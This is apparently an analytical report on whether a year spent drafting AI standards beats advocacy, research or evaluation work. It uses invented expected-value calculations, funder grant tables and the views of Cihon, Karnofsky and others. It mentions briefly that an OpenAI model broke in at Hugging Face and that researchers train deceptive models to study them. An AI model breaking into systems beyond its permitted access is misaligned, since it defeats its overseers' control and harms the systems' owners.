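The formula is more useful if the person recalculates it as circumstances change. *Assessing Advocacy* recommends a new estimate whenever a critical event occurs. The organisers of the oil shale campaign learned from this exercise that they were trying to win over insiders who had no authority to deliver the policy. A drafter may likewise discover that the colleagues they have persuaded have no influence over how their national bodies vote.

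Suppose, again with invented inputs, that the drafter has served two of the three years and that leaving now would give up 0.008 of the share, because some clauses would have no one to defend them when the comments come in. The numerator and the denominator both count only the remaining year.

| Event | Arrives in time | Binds | Years left | Value per remaining year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.0012 |
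| The committee votes to leave out frontier models | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| The publication date slips by a year | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.0004 |
| A new law cites the text | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.0028 |

If nothing has changed, staying and moving to advocacy are equally good options, and the trouble of changing jobs probably favours staying. If the drafter loses a vote on scope, they should usually leave, unless the committee has promised a separate project on frontier models. A new law that cites the text is a strong reason to stay, although it will also attract other experts and may reduce the drafter's share.

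If a date slips, the drafter could cut back to a tenth of their time instead of leaving, and return when the comments arrive. Leaving at the first setback can be a mistake. A campaign to protect the Wyoming Range from oil and gas drilling lost its main ally in the US Senate when he died in 2007, and high gas prices then increased support for drilling. The campaign found a new sponsor, and Congress protected 1.2 million acres in 2009.

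New information can also move the inputs in opposite directions, so a drafter who reacts only to the bad news could leave a post whose estimated value has risen. More than a year after funding a tuberculosis drug trial, Open Philanthropy lowered its estimate of the trial's chance of success from 40 to about 30 percent and moved its forecast for widespread use of the drug back by ten years. But it also concluded that the grant had brought the treatment forward by about three years, not one, and the estimated return rose overall.

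### Common mistakes

Drafters can't recover the two years they have spent on a committee by staying, but they find it hard to leave because leaving seems to waste that time. The opposite error is to keep dividing the expected benefit by three years when only one remains, which makes a nearly finished standard look like a worse use of time than it is. Drafters are less likely to make either error if they write down, before joining, when they will review the decision and the figure at which they will leave.

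A drafter can also overstate the result by claiming credit for the whole standard. Setting the share at 1 gives 0.05 per person-year, fifty times the original result, and makes almost any seat look better than almost any alternative. Funders who divide credit among everyone involved avoid this error, but their percentages don't measure how much the outcome depends on each participant. If a project needs experts from five countries and exactly five promise them, each country has a counterfactual share of 100 percent, while an equal division of credit would give each 20 percent. Someone choosing a job needs the counterfactual share, which can overlap with other people's shares.

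The last common mistake is to compare a real seat, with its delays and tedious meetings, to an ideal alternative in which every experiment works. Acumen Fund, which invests in businesses that serve poor people, compares each investment to the best alternative charitable option. For a loan to a Tanzanian maker of long-lasting bed nets, the alternative was a grant of the same size to a charity that would hand out ordinary nets. *Calculated Impact* reports that the loan came out about 24 times as cost-effective. But Acumen assumed both options would succeed, which probably overstated the loan's advantage, since starting a production line can go wrong in more ways than giving away nets.

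The drafter also might not get the alternative job. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* argues that trying to move into the field can be rational even if the attempt will probably fail, but the comparison then has to include the failures. Suppose the drafter has a 40 percent chance of getting the advocacy post and would otherwise take a job worth 0.0005 a year. Turning down the committee is then worth about 0.0008 per person-year, less than the 0.001 from the committee seat, even though the advocacy post is worth more than the seat.

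## How funders have decided

Since 2021, two philanthropic funders have given or pledged about $3 million to independent organisations that work on AI standards. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, made most of the earlier grants. Most of the later ones came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which advises Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, on his donations. Neither funder appears to have published an estimate of what a standards grant achieves. The main evidence of their reasoning is the size of the grants, along with a few paragraphs by people who advised on the grants or gave their own money.

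### The grants

Open Philanthropy usually made simultaneous grants to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports academic work on catastrophic risks, and the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) at the University of California, Berkeley. In July 2021, BERI received $300,000 (Good Ventures, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, 2021) and CLTC received $25,000 (Good Ventures, *Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity*, 2021).

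| Year | Funder | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy | BERI | $300,000 |
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy | CLTC | $25,000 |
| 2022 | Open Philanthropy | BERI | $210,000 |
| 2022 | Open Philanthropy | CLTC | $20,000 |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | BERI | $713,000 |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | CLTC | $200,000 |
| Undated | Open Philanthropy | AI Standards Lab | $200,000 |
| 2023 | Tallinn, through Lightspeed Grants | SaferAI | $325,800 |
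| 2024 | SFF | AI Standards Lab and Holtman Systems Research | $184,000 |
| 2024 | SFF | SaferAI | $95,000 |
| 2025 | SFF | AI Standards Lab and Holtman Systems Research | $228,000, plus up to $100,000 in matching |
| 2025 | SFF | SaferAI | $200,000, plus up to $111,000 in matching |
| 2025 | SFF | BERI's collaboration with CLTC | $141,000 |

Good Ventures gives no date for the grant to AI Standards Lab. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists the Lightspeed grant under the name of SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos.

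Tallinn promised AI Standards Lab one dollar for every outside dollar it raised by 30 September 2026, so the lab may have received between $228,000 and $328,000.

The rows add up to $3.05 million, but some of that paid for other work. SFF's grants were for general support, and SaferAI also rates developers and does risk modelling. Without SaferAI and the 2025 grant to BERI, the total is $2.18 million. Some of this may also have paid for documents that no standards body votes on, because Open Philanthropy said its 2024 grants were for developing risk management frameworks and analysing standards. In 2021 it had written of developing and implementing standards.

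The table omits some funding. Open Philanthropy had already supported BERI in January 2020, and SaferAI has several funders that it can't name publicly. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety*, which collects grant records, lists $269,000 for Holtman Systems Research in 2023. SFF's announcement for the second half of that year doesn't include this grant, so it may belong to an earlier round.

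$2.18 million would pay for 10 to 13 full-time drafters for three years at the lower rates in the cost sheet above, or just under four at $100 an hour.

Neither funder appears to have announced a new standards grant for 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million this year and expected to announce its main recommendations in September, but the results don't seem to be out yet.

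### Spending on the alternatives

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) allow a direct comparison of two annual rounds of recommendations. The 2025 figures include matching pledges.

| Recipient | Main work | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Standards Lab and Holtman Systems Research | Standards | $184,000 | $328,000 |
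| SaferAI | Standards, ratings, risk research | $95,000 | $311,000 |
| METR | Evaluation | $204,000 | $548,000 |
| FAR AI | Technical research | $383,000 | $919,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Advocacy | $1,621,000 | $772,000 |
| Encode | Advocacy | $50,000 | $516,000 |
| Secure AI Project | Advocacy | None listed | $383,000 |
| **Whole round** | | **$19.0 million** | **$34.3 million** |

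AI Standards Lab received about 1 percent of the money in both years, while the round grew by 80 percent. In 2025 the three advocacy groups, all of which had sponsored state AI bills, together received $1.67 million, five times as much as the lab.

The gap is wider at Coefficient Giving. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the funder gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face. That grant is more than 20 times the funder's seven standards grants combined.

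Standards work may receive less funding than research because it costs less, rather than because funders undervalue it. A drafter needs a salary and a travel budget, whereas a research group may need dozens of staff and a lot of computing power. Funders may also have had too few applicants, since only a handful of independent groups work on AI standards.

### What the next dollar would have bought

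SFF asks its advisers, called recommenders, to estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each organisation. The recommenders revise their estimates after talking to one another. Tallinn decides how much to defer to each recommender, and software uses his decisions and the estimates to calculate the grants.

SFF also used these estimates to simulate adding $15 million to the round. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports that SaferAI would have received another $240,000 and METR another $1.21 million. METR received 1.6 percent of the actual round but would have received 8 percent of the extra money, while SaferAI's share would have risen only from 0.9 to 1.6 percent. The recommenders evidently saw much more unmet need at METR.

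AI Standards Lab isn't listed among the groups that would have received more. SFF left an organisation off that list if its extra grant was below both $100,000 and a tenth of its request. The lab may have had nearly enough funding. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the recommenders, thought that between $250,000 and $2 million would fully fund it, and $328,000 is within that range. For a donor considering the lab, his estimate is more useful than knowing that standards receive 1 percent of the budget.

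The grants to standards groups also depended on very few people. In 2025 SFF divided its twelve recommenders into a Main Track of six and two specialised tracks of three each. The Main Track recommended nearly $15 million in grants, none of it to AI Standards Lab, SaferAI or BERI's work with CLTC. The three-person Freedom Track, which included Mowshowitz, accounted for almost four-fifths of the money for AI Standards Lab and SaferAI.

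SFF designed the process to favour projects that excite at least one recommender over those that everyone finds acceptable. An allocation of zero from the Main Track is therefore weak evidence against standards work, especially since its members could see that others were willing to fund it. But with a different Freedom Track, both groups might have received much less.

### The reasons donors gave

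Mowshowitz supports AI Standards Lab because somebody has to write standards and few people want to. He calls it "thankless work" that "can really matter", a view based partly on his own work on the details of bills. He also reports that official documents have incorporated some of the lab's text, and that the lab impressed another recommender with a background in standards. This raised his confidence in the lab to high, but he recommends it only to donors who already want to fund standards writing and doesn't claim that donors should want to.

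The strongest public doubts are about relevance. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, Dickens (2024) passed over the lab because its standards "are rarely directly relevant to x-risk", meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. He accepted that standards for smaller risks might make the larger ones easier to regulate, but he preferred groups that work on the larger risks directly. The lab also didn't seem to be asking for donations. Dickens still listed it, alongside the much larger GovAI, among groups he might fund if he had a lot more money.

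Dickens also thought, with 70 percent confidence, that going from no regulation to mediocre regulation matters more than going from mediocre to good. Standards mostly do the second, so this belief makes them look even less valuable. It was a good reason to fund advocacy first in 2024, when no American state had a frontier AI law. That reason is weaker now that three states have such laws and Illinois auditors will need criteria. Dickens himself listed turning safety ideas into enforceable standards among the neglected projects in his 2025 report for Rethink Priorities.

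He was mostly right about the standards JTC 21 is writing, which concern products such as hiring software, but less right about the lab, which catalogued the risks of general-purpose models and contributed to the EU's code of practice.

Adam Gleave, who leads FAR AI, funded SaferAI through Manifund, a website where selected people distribute donors' money. He gave it most of the roughly $125,000 he had left, about a quarter of his whole budget there. He praised SaferAI's reputation, varied expertise and contacts among policymakers, but he worried about its management. It was growing fast under inexperienced leaders while working on standards, ratings and policy advice at once, and he expected the spread of projects to strain them. SaferAI told him it would try a narrower focus for six months.

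Gleave's grant may have paid for very little standards work. SaferAI planned to spend its next $300,000 on machine learning researchers to develop risk models, a salary for its director, more hours from senior part-time staff and a pool of research assistants, none of them drafters. A donor who gave because SaferAI had written excellent clauses would therefore mostly have been paying for other work. A donor who wants more drafting could ask what the next hire will do, or restrict the grant to a drafting post.

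Campos later stepped down to start a company. His record had impressed Mowshowitz, who nevertheless lists SaferAI at low confidence and says that, with Campos gone, donors would need to re-evaluate it before giving a substantial sum.

All three donors limited their research. Dickens spent an hour or two on each organisation and stopped at the first reason not to donate. Mowshowitz says that time constraints made him rely on rules of thumb. Gleave had not searched extensively for other projects and claimed only that SaferAI cleared his general bar. None of them compared a standards grant with a specific alternative in any detail, so their disagreement is weak evidence about how good standards grants are.

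Mowshowitz also objects to looking only at the margin. He argues that if donors fund only work that would otherwise collapse, organisations learn to put their best work at risk and well-run groups lose out. Suppose a standards group has enough money for its committee seats and needs more only for a newsletter. A donor who looks only at the margin would refuse, and the group might then tell the next donor that the seats are in danger. This is a good reason to fund reliable groups for longer periods, but it doesn't help an individual choose between two jobs, because one person can't spend the same working year in both.

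### What a grantmaker can check

A standards grant leaves more of a paper trail than most policy work.

| Evidence | How to check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Text adopted | Compare the grantee's proposals with later drafts | Another expert might have proposed the same thing |
| Posts held | Ask who edits the draft or leads the working group | An editor mostly records what the group agrees |
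| Votes won | Look at the ballot, and ask national bodies why they voted as they did | One expert rarely decides the result |
| Later use | See whether a law, auditor or developer cites the clause | It can take years |

The number of changes a grantee gets into a draft standard is a misleading measure of the grantee's influence. One grantee might get thirty terminology corrections accepted and still achieve less than another that gets a single "should" changed to "shall" in the clause on testing, which turns a recommendation into a requirement. Votes are even harder to interpret, since a standard that passes by 28 countries to 2 would almost certainly have passed without the grantee.

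A grantmaker also can't see what the standard would have contained without the grant, and may never hear about a harmful clause that the grantee talked a colleague out of proposing. When a developer changes its practice, its staff may not know whether the standard, a customer or a recent accident prompted the change.

The influence of other policy grants is also hard to judge. Mowshowitz writes of the Simon Institute, which works on international AI governance, that useful diplomacy and mere talk can look alike for a long time. He found it just as hard to say how much of Britain's shift towards regulating frontier models was due to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, so he asked a contact with experience in the UK government. SFF still recommended $400,000 for the Simon Institute and $565,000 for the Centre in 2025.

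Funders of standards work could make the same kind of phone call. They would probably learn the most from an expert at a company that opposed the grantee's proposals, because that person has no reason to flatter the grantee.

They could also ask for forecasts. Suppose a grantee wants five changes to a draft, and before the meeting an independent expert puts the chance of each happening without the grantee at 90, 80, 50, 20 and 10 percent. If the committee adopts the first four, the grantee can claim four successes, but its expected counterfactual contribution is only 1.6 changes (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.8). If the committee adopts only the last two, the contribution is 1.7 (0.8 + 0.9). The forecasts are guesses, but nobody can adjust them after seeing the result.

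SFF recommends grants about once a year, and a European standard takes at least three years to draft, so a funder on that schedule has to decide at least twice whether to renew a grant before the standard is published. Open Philanthropy renewed its support for BERI in 2021, 2022 and 2024, and the last grant was more than three times the size of the one before. Open Philanthropy was presumably satisfied with the results, but it doesn't seem to have published what the earlier grants achieved.

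### Whether someone else would pay

A grant has no effect if another funder would have paid for the same work. If a $200,000 grant supports a drafter, and there is a 40 percent chance that another funder would have paid for that drafter, the grant adds an expected 0.6 drafters. Each additional drafter therefore effectively costs about $333,000.

Public money is the most likely substitute for philanthropic funding in Europe, where the EU already subsidises some experts and interest groups. But the EU mostly pays for standards it has asked for, and it hasn't asked for any on general-purpose models. A philanthropist who funds a European expert on quality management may well be paying for work that public money would have covered, but this is much less likely for an expert on loss of control.

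Companies already pay many of the people who take part in standards meetings. Companies have good reason to want a standard that makes clear how to comply, so most standards would get written without philanthropy. They have much less reason to pay someone to argue for expensive tests. Manifund's page on SaferAI also describes significant lobbying by AI companies to obstruct safety standards that civil society proposes.

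METR, which evaluates AI models, is a similar case. Mowshowitz thinks developers would ideally pay all of its costs, and observes that they don't. If they did, outsiders would trust METR less. Developer funding would also reduce trust in a standards drafter who claims to be independent, so the case for a grant is strongest when it pays for a seat whose holder will argue for positions that companies and governments wouldn't pay anyone to defend.

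Private standards could be an exception. AI Standards Lab plans to shift some of its work towards them, and OpenAI has said it will develop voluntary standards with other developers. Companies would probably pay for that drafting themselves, but outside critics of the drafts would still need other funding.

Much more philanthropic money may be coming. Stan reports that the next wave of AI safety funding depended on two stock market listings, and Anthropic has since gone public. If its staff give away a large part of their gains, finding good people to draft standards may become harder than funding their salaries.

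Safety funding could also shrink if AI companies lose value. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of the wealth of Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving, is tied to AI. He asks how likely the leading developers are to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years. One commenter on a draft said that Claude's estimate was 10 percent and that their own would be higher, if anything. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI slowed down.

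For standards, the opposite seems more likely. If AI progress slowed, a three-year standard would have a better chance of being ready in time, but its funders would then have less to spend. Funders who believe this could pay for all three years at the start, so that a fall in share prices wouldn't force the person they fund to leave the committee before it finished.

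## Why strategists disagree about the marginal value

Two people can agree that AI standards are important and still disagree by a factor of 30 about the value of one more expert on a committee. Their estimates rest on five premises:

- how soon AI will match the best human experts
- whether the leading developers or the companies behind them cause most of the risk
- whether safety methods are mature enough to write down
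- whether standards prepare the way for law
- how crowded the committees are, compared with the alternatives

The formula in the worked comparison multiplies its inputs, so differences compound. If one person's view on each of the five premises makes a seat look twice as valuable as the other person's view does, their estimates differ by a factor of 32 (2^5), even though neither holds an extreme view on any premise.

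### Cihon's case for committees

In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019) called standards bodies an "efficient venue" for AI researchers who wanted to influence regulation worldwide. Committees settle disputes by technical argument, so a single expert has more influence there than in a few minutes of testimony to legislators. Trade rules, regulators and large customers then spread the finished standards around the world.

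Cihon recommended joining only some standards committees. Companies adopt some standards willingly, such as those for Wi-Fi, because everyone gains from compatible products. But a company can gain by ignoring a standard that limits the harm it does to others, so somebody has to enforce it. Cihon put safety rules for AI research in this second group and thought they were unlikely to appear without a deliberate effort by the AI community. He saw no need for AI researchers to join committees on autonomous vehicles, because the manufacturers already have good reasons to want safe products.

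Cihon's advice is about marginal value, because it directs people to the gaps that other participants' interests leave. However, he compared committees with other ways of shaping policy, not with a year of research or evaluation. His view of legislatures is also outdated, because advocacy groups have since sponsored and helped write AI bills in California, which gives outsiders far more influence than testimony does.

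Committee work may also be a less efficient use of a newcomer's time. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) interviewed 50 experts on AI standards. One estimated that it takes over 18 months to become comfortable with the process, which is more than half of the three-year post in the worked comparison. A newcomer's marginal value can even be negative at first. Some interviewees said that people who couldn't attend consistently had slowed the work, because new arrivals reopened questions on which the group had nearly agreed.

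### Whether standards reach the leading developers

One of Cihon's examples shows the limits of standards. By 2017, organisations in 171 countries held more than 360,000 certificates for ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, and certification could cost over $100,000 per facility. Cihon credited the standard with spreading good practice to middle-tier firms that didn't compete on their environmental record. It did not solve the larger environmental problems, and he expected AI standards to be a partial solution too.

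He later described this as a key limitation. Standards spread good practice from the leading companies to everyone else, so they rarely change what the leaders do. He still wanted safety experts to join existing committees, and suggested that a separate standards body for AI safety could make sense.

Some critics go further and argue that, to be safe, a developer will have to do more than any standard requires. Compliance would then distract careful companies while careless ones ignored the standard and pulled ahead.

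An example with invented numbers shows when the critics would be right. Suppose a careful developer has a 60 percent chance of building very powerful AI first, with a 5 percent risk of catastrophe if it does. A careless rival has the other 40 percent, with a 20 percent risk. The total risk is 11 percent (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20). If compliance slows the careful developer until the race is even, and the standard makes neither company safer, the total rises to 12.5 percent. But if the rival also has to comply, and its risk falls to 15 percent, the total in an even race is 10 percent. The standard lowers the total risk if it brings the rival's risk below 17 percent.

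The critics' argument therefore assumes that careful developers have nothing to gain from a standard and that careless ones can ignore it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gives reasons to doubt both assumptions. Its reviewers found that companies' safety practices fell below emerging standards, including the EU code of practice, and that companies still lacked basics such as independent oversight and measurable thresholds. The index also credits China's binding rules and voluntary national standards with giving Chinese firms stronger baseline accountability than Western firms on some indicators. The findings are a year old, and accountability is not the same as safety, but they suggest that leading developers could still learn from standards.

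### What written rules did inside one company

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, led the 2026 rewrite of the company's safety framework. His account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, supports both sides of the debate over whether written requirements distract a careful developer.

Anthropic's old framework set a target for resisting jailbreaks that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Meeting it took work from many teams with other priorities, and Karnofsky believes the company would not have reached the same level of protection without something like the framework. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. He also worries that the framework's focus on securing model weights led the company to neglect many small, unglamorous security improvements.

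Strict rules can also discourage honesty. According to GovAI, Anthropic argued that the old framework gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because the declaration would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

Written rules can evidently change what a leading developer does, though they also hinder its other safety work somewhat. But Anthropic could rewrite its own rules when they worked badly, whereas it would have to wait for a committee to revise an external standard. Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, its president, so the specific events he describes deserve more weight than his overall verdict on the new policy.

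### Karnofsky's route to standards

In *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century* (2024), Karnofsky called international standards "a central piece" of making AI go well. He wanted researchers to develop tests for dangerous capabilities, companies to adopt safeguards that the results would trigger, and governments eventually to enforce the rules. He recommended jobs at the UK AI Safety Institute, METR and three AI developers, along with policy fellowships in Washington, but no positions on standards committees.

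The omission is weak evidence against committee work, because Karnofsky mostly limited his list to organisations with at least ten open roles, which would exclude almost any independent group that works on AI standards. But it shows that a person can think standards are very important and still send people to work on them elsewhere.

Karnofsky thought companies' voluntary practices would become a floor for regulation if political will was strong, and might be the best available protection if it was weak. He also thought even a vague rule that a company could game would help, because companies dislike falling short of a standard they have publicly set themselves. He expected governments to hire people who already worked on such rules and to copy their work.

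Events have partly borne him out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that legislation uses developers' frameworks as a source and point of reference. However, its outside assessment of twelve of those frameworks used 65 criteria derived from established risk management standards in AI and other industries. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) also treats frameworks and standards as complementary, and compares them to recommend how future risk management standards for frontier AI should develop.

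By 2025 Karnofsky saw many more useful things for safety researchers to do. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded that July, he listed 39 projects, including blocking hidden loyalties in AI systems and training deceptive models to study them. If he is right, the opportunity cost of a committee seat has risen since Cihon wrote, even if the seat is as valuable as it was then.

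The two also disagree about the race to build powerful AI. Cihon hoped that shared standards would build trust among competing developers and states. Karnofsky doubts that trust is the main problem, because many competitors don't believe in the risks and don't want to slow down. If he is right, a voluntary standard would do little to restrain them, and an expert should favour work that a government is likely to enforce. Karnofsky says in the interview that he sees no way to reach a truly low level of risk without government policy.

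### Leaving the frontier to faster bodies

Roberts and Ziosi recommend that traditional standards bodies handle "trailing-edge" issues, where good practice is well established, and concentrate on procedures and management. They would leave the detailed specifications for newer problems, such as how to test the latest models, to industry consortia and government AI institutes.

Roberts and Ziosi's interviews support the case for dividing the work. Interviewees reported low adoption of all but a few standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001, and companies felt overwhelmed by overlapping documents from different organisations. ISO and IEC have faster procedures, but Roberts and Ziosi consider them still too slow for AI and more open to corporate capture.

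The interviews focused on fairness in language models, and the two researchers don't claim that the results apply to all of advanced AI. Fairness is an unusually hard subject for a technical committee because countries disagree about what it means. One interviewee said that a standard based on the American four-fifths rule, which compares how often an employer selects people from different groups, would be illegal to use in Britain. Experts may agree more easily on how to report a cyberattack test, but the problem of speed applies to both subjects.

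Some developers now take part in both kinds of work. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that the company participates in the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, although the interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent from standards committees. OpenAI also helped found the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards into practical criteria for outside assessors. Someone who wants to write detailed tests might achieve more at Appia than at ISO, provided Appia gives independent experts real influence.

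A government AI safety institute is another option. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* argues that these institutes are well placed to contribute to standards because they have technical staff and can bring governments and companies together. Roberts and Ziosi found that the institutes' links with standards bodies appeared weak. A model tester at an institute could therefore help strengthen those links while still testing models.

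Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that a US federal regulator set the safety standards itself, drawing on industry practice, government analysis and independent research. The standards could never fall below a level already set. If Congress passed such a law, someone would probably have more influence working for the regulator than sitting on a committee whose text the regulator could ignore.

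Taking part can also do harm by lending credibility to a weak standard. *More Skeptical About Standards (and value-aligned design and AI non-exceptionalism)* (Bryson, 2023) adds to this worry by raising the concern that standards too often serve regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to their own advantage.

### How the premises change the answer

**Timelines** matter because a standard can arrive too late. This is a much stronger objection to working through a slow committee than to writing a short specification outside one.

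**The source of the risk** determines how much raising minimum safety standards helps. Suppose a standard lowers the risk from followers by 30 percent and the risk from leading developers by 2 percent. It removes 24.4 percent of the total risk if followers cause 80 percent of that total, but only 7.6 percent if leading developers do. Someone who expects the first very powerful system to decide the outcome will therefore value the standard much less than someone who worries about dozens of companies copying that system.

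Whether **safety methods are mature enough** depends on what the committee wants to standardise. In his 2019 report, Cihon suggested starting with a checklist in which researchers would record what a system should do, how they had made it robust and how they would monitor and control it. He thought even tentative practices were better than none. Other supporters hope a standard could restrict AI agents' internet access or give countries a common basis for monitoring, though they don't expect it to solve alignment. They also accept that committees should use researchers' time carefully.

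A standard that sets a danger threshold needs much better science. Karnofsky reports that Anthropic activated stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A standards committee will struggle to set a danger threshold if a leading developer can't tell whether its own model exceeds it.

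Standards work should come before advocacy if legislators wait for agreed methods, but advocacy should come first if they act without them, as three American states did.

**Crowding** is hard to judge from a head count. *Generative AI and international standardization* (2025) reports that JTC 21 has more than 140 experts, an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 contributors, and more than 40 work items. If each person worked on one item, there would be three or four people per item by the lowest count and about 50 by the highest.

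One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. An independent expert working 40 hours would spend half as much time on standards as the companies' people do, rather than a sixteenth. This is a good argument for paying one full-time drafter rather than sending eight volunteers for five hours each.

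Together, the premises point to quite different jobs.

| Time left | Main source of risk | Methods | Law | Best use of the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Leading developers | Immature | None likely | Research, evaluation or work inside a developer |
| 2 years | Leading developers | Ready | Audits about to begin | A short specification outside the committees |
| 10 years | Followers | Ready | Will refer to standards | A committee seat |
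| 10 years | Followers | Ready | None yet | Advocacy, then a committee seat |
| 10 years | Leading developers | Immature | Will refer to standards | Research, then a committee seat |

The number of experts already on a committee can overturn any of these. If it already has three experts in the relevant tests, a fourth might do more good as an occasional reviewer, even in the case in the third row. If it has none, a few days of advice could also be worth giving in the case in the first row.

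### Disputes that evidence could settle

Crowding should be the easiest premise to check, because strategists can measure it without agreeing about the future of AI. National standards bodies could publish how many experts attend each working group, how many hours they spend and which skills are missing.

Adoption is harder to measure because, according to Roberts and Ziosi, no public datasets show who adopts which standards. A survey could ask developers which documents had led them to change a test, a safeguard or a release date in the past year. If the leading companies could name several examples, the claim that standards rarely affect them would look much weaker. If only smaller companies could, Cihon's later view would look right.

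A developer could test the claim that standards work distracts safety staff by comparing what they did before and after it adopted a new requirement. The value of the projects they dropped is more useful to know than the hours spent, since a hundred hours of compliance work might replace either a promising experiment or a report of little use. Researchers could also trace the wording of AI laws back to earlier standards and company policies to see which ones legislators copy.

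The dispute over timelines will settle itself, but probably too late to help someone choosing a job in 2027.

### Disputes about strategy and values

Other disagreements would remain even with better data. Karnofsky wants the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain", and opposes asking responsible developers to slow down while others continue. People who distrust the companies prefer rigid commitments, and Mowshowitz treats Anthropic's decision to drop some of its commitments as a matter of trust. Past behaviour is relevant, but if no company pauses, nobody will learn whether a pause by one would have persuaded governments to act.

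People also disagree about who should decide how much risk is acceptable. A committee can say how to measure the chance that a model helps with a cyberattack, but it can't use technical expertise alone to decide whether one in a thousand is low enough. Someone who thinks elected governments should make that choice may prefer to work for a legislator or a regulator, even if a committee would finish sooner.

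Finally, strategists care about different harms. Dickens passed over AI Standards Lab largely because its standards seemed distant from the risk of extinction. Someone who cares as much about unfair hiring software as about catastrophe has much less reason to hesitate, because JTC 21 is already writing the standards they want to improve.
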